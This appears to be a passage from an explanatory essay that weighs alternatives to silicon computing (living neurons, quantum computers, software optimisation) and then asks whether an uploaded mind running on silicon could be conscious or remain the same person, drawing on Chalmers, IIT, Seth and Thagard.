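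**Living neurons** are attractive because a brain runs on 20 watts. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong somewhat better than chance. Electrodes sent the cells signals indicating where the ball was, then a predictable signal when they hit it and an unpredictable one when they missed. In 2025 the company began selling a machine for about $35,000 that contains living human neurons, which live for up to six months.

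A rack of 30 of these machines draws up to about 1,000 watts, or 33 watts each. Each machine can therefore use more power than a whole human brain, with less than a hundred-thousandth as many neurons, because most of the power goes to electronics and life support. Larger cultures would spread that power over more cells, but they would need something like blood vessels to keep the inner cells alive. Nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, so these machines lack one of the main advantages of software.

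### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the most frequently mentioned replacement for silicon. Kaku expected them to take over around the end of the century, but they speed up only certain problems, and most of the work in AI isn't among them.

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s. Measuring the qubits gives only one pattern, at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, so a quantum computer can't simply try all 2ⁿ answers at once and pick out the right one. A quantum program is useful only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out. Programmers know how to do this very efficiently for some problems, mainly simulating the behaviour of molecules and breaking encryption that relies on large numbers being hard to factor.

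For most problems no such trick is known, and the best general method is Grover's search. Suppose one of N possible answers is right and the only way to find it is to test them. An ordinary computer needs N/2 tests on average. In Grover's method, the right answer starts with an amplitude of 1/√N, and each step raises it by about 2/√N at first. After about (π/4)√N steps the amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly give the right answer. With a trillion answers, Grover's method takes about 785,000 steps, while an ordinary computer needs an average of 500 billion tests. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better on this kind of search.

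**Error correction** uses up much of this gain. Qubits make errors far more often than transistors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. In the most common scheme, the surface code, a logical qubit of size d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Google's Willow chip demonstrated one of size 7 in 2024. It had an error about once in 700 cycles, and each increase of 2 in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. A long calculation might need an error rate of 10⁻¹². At Willow's rate of improvement:

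ln(1.43×10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²) / ln 2.14 ≈ 28 increases

The size would be 7 + 2 × 28 = 63, so each logical qubit would need 7,937 physical qubits. If better qubits cut errors fourfold with each increase in size, about 3,000 would be enough.

Correction also takes time. Assume, generously, that a logical operation takes 10 microseconds and that testing one answer takes 1,000 operations on either machine. The quantum computer then tests one answer every 10 milliseconds, while an H100 at top speed tests about 10¹² per second. Grover's search breaks even when

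(π/4) × √N × 10⁻² s = (N/2) × 10⁻¹² s

which gives N ≈ 2.5×10²⁰ and a running time of 3.9 years. For any smaller search, the H100 wins. With 1,000 H100s, the search would have to last 3,900 years before the quantum computer drew level. Using more quantum computers helps less than using more chips, because 1,000 of them sharing a search are only about 32 times as fast as one. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer did a more careful comparison and also concluded that quadratic speed-ups like Grover's are not enough for a practical advantage.

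A quantum computer can run any ordinary program, but very slowly. With 10,000 logical qubits all working at once, the machine in this example would perform a billion logical operations per second. An H100 performs about a million times as many 16-bit operations per second, and the quantum computer would need hundreds of logical operations to do each of those. Loading a large model's parameters would also be slow.

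Kaku's prediction that quantum computers will replace silicon is therefore very unlikely to come true for computing in general. Quantum computers are more likely to work alongside silicon chips, which they need to identify errors. They may contribute most to ordinary computing by simulating molecules, if that helps chemists find better materials for chips.

### Getting more from silicon

Engineers can also improve computers without changing the transistor. Koomey cites a 2020 *Science* paper by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, *There's plenty of room at the Top*. In one example, they multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 grids of numbers on an 18-core computer.

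| Version of the program | Time | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|---|
| Python | about 7 hours | 1× |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11× |
| C | 9 minutes | 47× |
| Using all the cores | 70 seconds | 366× |
| Arranging the work to suit the caches | 3.8 seconds | 6,727× |
| Using the processor's special instructions | 0.41 seconds | 62,806× |

The hardware was the same throughout. The multiplication takes about 1.4×10¹¹ operations, so an H100 at its top FP16 speed could do it in 0.14 milliseconds, about 3,000 times faster again. Part of that gain comes from using shorter numbers and the rest from the chip's design, which suits this kind of work.

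Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be less regular than those from shrinking transistors. AI developers have already made most of the gains in the table, since nobody trains large models in plain Python. Ordinary software has far more room to improve than large training runs, which by Fu's figures would be only about five times as fast even with perfect software.

Specialised chips have a similar history. Google's first TPU, an AI chip it began using in 2015, did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as the processors and GPUs it was compared with. Another gain of that size would be hard to get because AI chips are already specialised, although a manufacturer could specialise further by building a chip for just one model.

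General-purpose processors may still have room to become more efficient. In November 2026, Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* presented a processor that the company's AI systems had designed from the instruction set to the final layout. The company says it does 4.59 times as much work per joule as a modern processor core on 25 programs, 15 of which were held back until the final test. The figure is for one core rather than a complete computer, and it still needs to be confirmed on a manufactured chip, because the design is so far only a layout file for a factory. If the figure is confirmed, designers have missed a large gain in a type of chip they have been refining for decades.

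### From the laboratory to mass production

New devices have usually taken decades to get from the laboratory to mass production, even when they kept silicon as the main material.

| Change | First demonstration | Mass production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium-type gate insulators | late 1990s | 2007 | about 10 years |
| Fin-shaped channels | 1989 | 2011 | 22 years |
| Gates that surround the channel | 1988 | 2022 | 34 years |
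| Printing with extreme ultraviolet light | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years |
| Superconducting logic | 1960s | none | about 60 years so far |
| Reversible silicon chips | late 1990s | none | nearly 30 years so far |
| Carbon nanotube transistors | 1998 | none | 28 years so far |
| Single-sheet MoS₂ transistors | 2011 | none | 15 years so far |

The delays were partly by choice. Manufacturers didn't need fins while flat transistors were still improving, and they moved faster once they needed them. Improvements in ordinary chips also held back reversible computing. *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2021) dates the first reversible chips to 1996–99, but industry lost interest.

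Development can be quicker when a company already has the factories and needs only a new structure. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's NanoStack, which keeps silicon and stacks the transistors, could reach the market in about five years. Even that estimate assumes the remaining work goes well.

If Ho and colleagues' trend continues, silicon would reach its energy limit around 2043 (range 2036 to 2049). MoS₂ transistors would enter mass production between 2033 and 2045 if they take 22 to 34 years from their first demonstration, as fins and surrounding gates did. They could therefore arrive before silicon reaches its limit, but they would mainly improve density. The timeline is also optimistic because it is based only on technologies that succeeded.

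Reversible silicon has a better chance of arriving before the limit. Existing factories can make it, as they did with Ice River on a mature "22 nm" process, and it addresses energy use directly. Demand for it by then will depend mostly on chip prices. If chips remain much more expensive than the electricity they use, buyers will prefer fast chips that waste energy.

A new technology's first product also wouldn't replace silicon right away. A technology that starts with 0.1% of the world's computing power and doubles its share every year needs nine years to overtake all others combined. AI could shorten the research and design stages, perhaps by a lot. It can speed up manufacturing less, because a wafer takes around three months to go through an advanced process before anyone can test the chips and correct the next batch.

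## Could silicon run a mind at all, however fast it became?

A silicon computer could probably think as a person does, but researchers disagree about whether it could be conscious. If it couldn't be conscious, faster silicon chips would not help, and anyone hoping for digital immortality would need a different kind of machine.

People ask three different things about an upload:

- Does it think? That is, does it reason, remember and decide as the person would?
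- Is it conscious? Does it feel like anything to be the upload?
- Is it the same person, or only a copy?

AI developers need only the first, because people judge AI by what it can do, but someone who wants to survive death needs all three. An upload that told the right family stories without feeling anything might comfort the relatives, but the dead person would gain nothing from it.

### Functionalism and substrate independence

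Functionalism is the view that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature cry out, pull away and want it to stop. If functionalism is right, minds may have substrate independence: the same mental states can occur in different materials. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", because some materials might be unable to support them.

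Uploading a mind to an ordinary computer relies on computational functionalism, the claim that the right computation is enough for consciousness. This claim is narrower than functionalism, so a functionalist can reject it. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* argues from within functionalism against the common belief that many different materials could support minds like ours. The brain's functions might depend so closely on its chemistry that only something very like a cell could perform them.

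*AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. However, being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that silicon could be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A functional organisation consists of a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do. The argument goes like this:

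1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same functional organisation but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job.
3. Along the way, consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none. No known basic law of nature has a break like that.
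5. If it fades, someone halfway through sees a pale pink while sincerely insisting that the red is bright. This person reasons perfectly well but is wrong about all of their own experiences.
6. Neither outcome is believable, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

A second version deals with the possibility that the copy is conscious but sees blue where the person sees red. If the surgeons replace a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the colour noticeably. They could install the silicon circuit for that tenth alongside the original neurons, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple on the desk change colour each time, and the person would never notice.

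Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who slowly goes blind while hearing their own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to exist somewhere in the brain, but every part of the brain is doing exactly what it did before. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. He argues that if consciousness depends on the material, experience would change during the operation, and that people often miss changes in their experience. Block's position is consistent, but it requires accepting that a rational person could be wrong about everything they feel.

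For uploading, the second step is the weak point. Seth gives several reasons to doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from harmful chemicals, which makes its signalling hard to separate from the processes that keep it alive. Chalmers had already answered this kind of objection. If silicon can't do what neurons do, no silicon copy can have the same organisation, so the principle doesn't apply. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar materials to have the required organisation.

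Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a good enough silicon copy would be conscious, and leaves open whether anyone could make one. A computer program has an easier task than a chip inside a skull, because it can calculate how nitric oxide spreads instead of detecting it. But simulating all of the brain's chemistry might take 34 GW per person even on the best possible silicon, so the objection may show that uploading would need far too much power to be practical, but not that it is impossible in principle.

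### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), and Christof Koch is one of its best-known supporters. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect each other in ways that would be lost if it were divided, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Two switches that each control the other's next state have some Φ, since cutting either connection changes what the pair can do. In a one-way chain, later switches never affect earlier ones, so a cut that blocks only backward effects changes nothing, and Φ is zero.

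According to integrated information theory, experience depends only on a system's physical connections, whatever program is running. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of three small circuits that count coins in the same way but have different causal structures. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Findlay, Marshall and colleagues including Tononi and Koch, applies the theory to a very simple computer that perfectly simulates another system. Under the theory, the two are not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated system does. The paper concludes that a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

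In a brain, billions of neurons affect each other directly and all at once. In an ordinary computer, each simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which do very little until a processor fetches them. The same circuits then process one neuron after another. It isn't obvious even to specialists whether this is enough to rule out consciousness under IIT. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions that Chalmers asked on social media for an explanation.

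Supporters of IIT would probably begin to disagree with Chalmers at a late stage of the replacement. He extends the argument by replacing each neuron with a tiny person, then letting these people take over each other's jobs and keep written records, until one person does everything. That person and the records are much like a processor and its memory. A supporter of IIT could accept a separate chip for every neuron but object when one chip does the work of thousands.

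The most serious problem for IIT is how to test it. Engineers can unroll any network with loops into a one-way chain that produces the same outputs for a fixed time. For example, three switches that run for 1,000 steps become a chain of 3,000 switches. According to IIT, the loop may be conscious and the chain can't be, yet both give the same answer to every question. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that this means no experiment based on what subjects say or do could show that IIT is right about the difference. Such experiments also couldn't show that IIT is right about a difference between a person and a perfect upload, since the two would behave the same way.

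*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that the dispute should depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. That is reasonable, since scientists often trust a well-tested theory about cases they can't check. But IIT is still highly controversial as an account of human brains, so it gives only weak grounds for confidence that an upload would feel nothing.

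### Seth's argument from life

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. One of his reasons is that brains, unlike computers, have no clear line between software and hardware. He uses the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Ordinary software is immortal because it gives the same results on any suitable machine, but keeping every 1 and 0 exact takes energy. A brain runs on so little power that it probably doesn't work this way. Any computation it performs would then be tied to its particular cells and would end when they die.

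Uploading would be impossible if nobody could separate a mind from those cells. But a computer can simulate a computation that depends on the quirks of its hardware, if the simulation includes those quirks. Seth accepts that a digital computer might approximate the brain's processes. But he argues that simulating something usually doesn't produce it ("Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer"), so he doubts that approximating those processes would be enough.

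A commenter in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that a simulated calculator really adds. Seth agrees that simulation is enough when what is simulated is a computation. The rainstorm comparison is therefore persuasive only to someone who already knows that consciousness is more like rain than like addition.

Seth also tries to explain why life would matter. On the theory he favours, the brain perceives by constantly guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting its guesses. Some of the most important guesses are about the body's own condition, such as its blood pressure, and help keep it within safe limits. Emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. Single cells regulate themselves too, and they continually rebuild their own parts, which computers don't do. Seth concludes that experience is rooted in the processes that keep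 an organism alive. He doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based, and says that he may be wrong altogether.

Some sympathetic readers doubt this explanation. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks the theory that the brain is a prediction machine is probably mistaken. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, considers it an empirical question whether the mental functions linked to consciousness need biological detail. Even if they do, engineers might still be able to reproduce that detail in silicon.

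Anyone who holds that consciousness requires life also faces a dilemma. If being alive changes how the brain processes signals, a sufficiently detailed emulation would include those changes. If being alive adds consciousness without changing the processing, it plays no part in making people say they are conscious, because an unfeeling upload would say so for the same reasons. Seth could accept the second option, but then nobody's reports of their experience could support his view over its rivals. He also notes that every known conscious creature is alive, but all of them are related, so they share many features that may have nothing to do with consciousness.

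### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues against substrate independence from the physics of energy:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material substrate.
3. Therefore, information processing depends on the substrate.
4. Therefore, substrate independence is false.

Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy, and that cooking may have allowed human brains to grow by making food easier to digest. An animal dies if it thinks too slowly or needs more food than it can find. He supports the second premise by comparing neurons, which run mainly on glucose, with chips, which run on electricity and use far more energy for similar work. He cites an estimate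 that a brain-sized artificial network would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers.

Thagard admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, since A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases. He also uses energy against the replacement argument, pointing out that chips are much larger than the neurons they would replace, have different timing and need a different power supply.

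Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow in the sense that matters for uploading. The premises show that the material affects how much energy a computation uses and how fast it runs. Intel's first microprocessor and an H100 use very different amounts of energy to add 3 and 5, but both get 8. Wasting energy would starve an animal but only raise an upload's electricity bill. To show that an upload would have no mind, Thagard would need a further premise, that a process stops being the same mental process when it uses more energy.

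Half a gigawatt is 25 million times the brain's 20 watts, but less than half the power of the largest data centre site in mid-2026. The material does not fix the size of this gap, because the Landauer limit is the same for a neuron and a transistor at the same temperature, so physics sets no higher minimum for silicon. At the estimated limit for conventional silicon chips, a spiking model of the brain would use 3.4 kW for its arithmetic, 170 times what the brain uses.

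The argument works better as a claim about what is practical. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post, distinguishes two claims. The first is that an arbitrarily detailed brain simulation would be conscious. The second is that a brain simulation would be conscious if it ran at normal speed on a computer that fits on the Earth's surface. An argument from energy use can't refute the first claim, but it could refute the second. If a mind required a model of every molecule, no computer on Earth could run one at normal speed.

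Chalmers had already considered the case in which a silicon replacement has too little room to do its work, and saw no reason why this should affect the principle. An upload also doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

Thagard also suggests that consciousness might depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use. It can't depend on glucose itself, because people stay conscious after weeks of fasting, when the brain gets more than half of its energy from ketones, which the body makes from fat. This doesn't rule out a need for living chemistry, since cells still have to burn the ketones. But Seth is the one who claims that consciousness needs living chemistry, and the four steps about energy don't establish it.

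### Silicon, brain-like chips and living tissue

| View | Upload on ordinary chips | Upload on brain-like chips | Upload in living tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | conscious, if detailed enough | conscious, if detailed enough | conscious, if detailed enough |
| IIT | not conscious in anything like our way | depends on the physical wiring | could be conscious, if wired like a brain |
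| Seth | very unlikely to be conscious | somewhat more plausible, but probably not alive | most plausible |
| Thagard | no good reason to expect consciousness | closer to the brain, but important differences remain | energy is no objection |

On the first three views, an upload on ordinary chips could still think. Under IIT, a computer could imitate any human function. Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, though some biological forms might be impossible to simulate. Thagard is more doubtful and leaves open whether computers can reproduce human thought.

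The term "brain-like" covers very different machines. Each core in Intel's Hala Point uses the same circuits to update about 8,000 artificial neurons in turn, so under IIT it may have the same problem as an ordinary processor. An analogue chip with a separate physical device for each connection would have a better chance. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) recommends judging such hardware separately instead of assuming it shares the limits of ordinary digital computers.

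Living tissue would satisfy Seth best, but using it would give up most of what makes uploading attractive. Nobody knows how to write a scanned mind into cells. Even if someone did, the tissue would need food and oxygen, could fall ill, and could not be paused or backed up like a file.

### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might not be the person whose brain was scanned. If the same scan ran on two computers, both uploads would remember the same childhood, but they would be two people, so they couldn't both be the original. Some philosophers think survival requires only the right continuity of memory and character, so a person could survive as an upload. Others think it requires the same living body or brain. Better chips wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every physical fact about the upload and still disagree about who it is.
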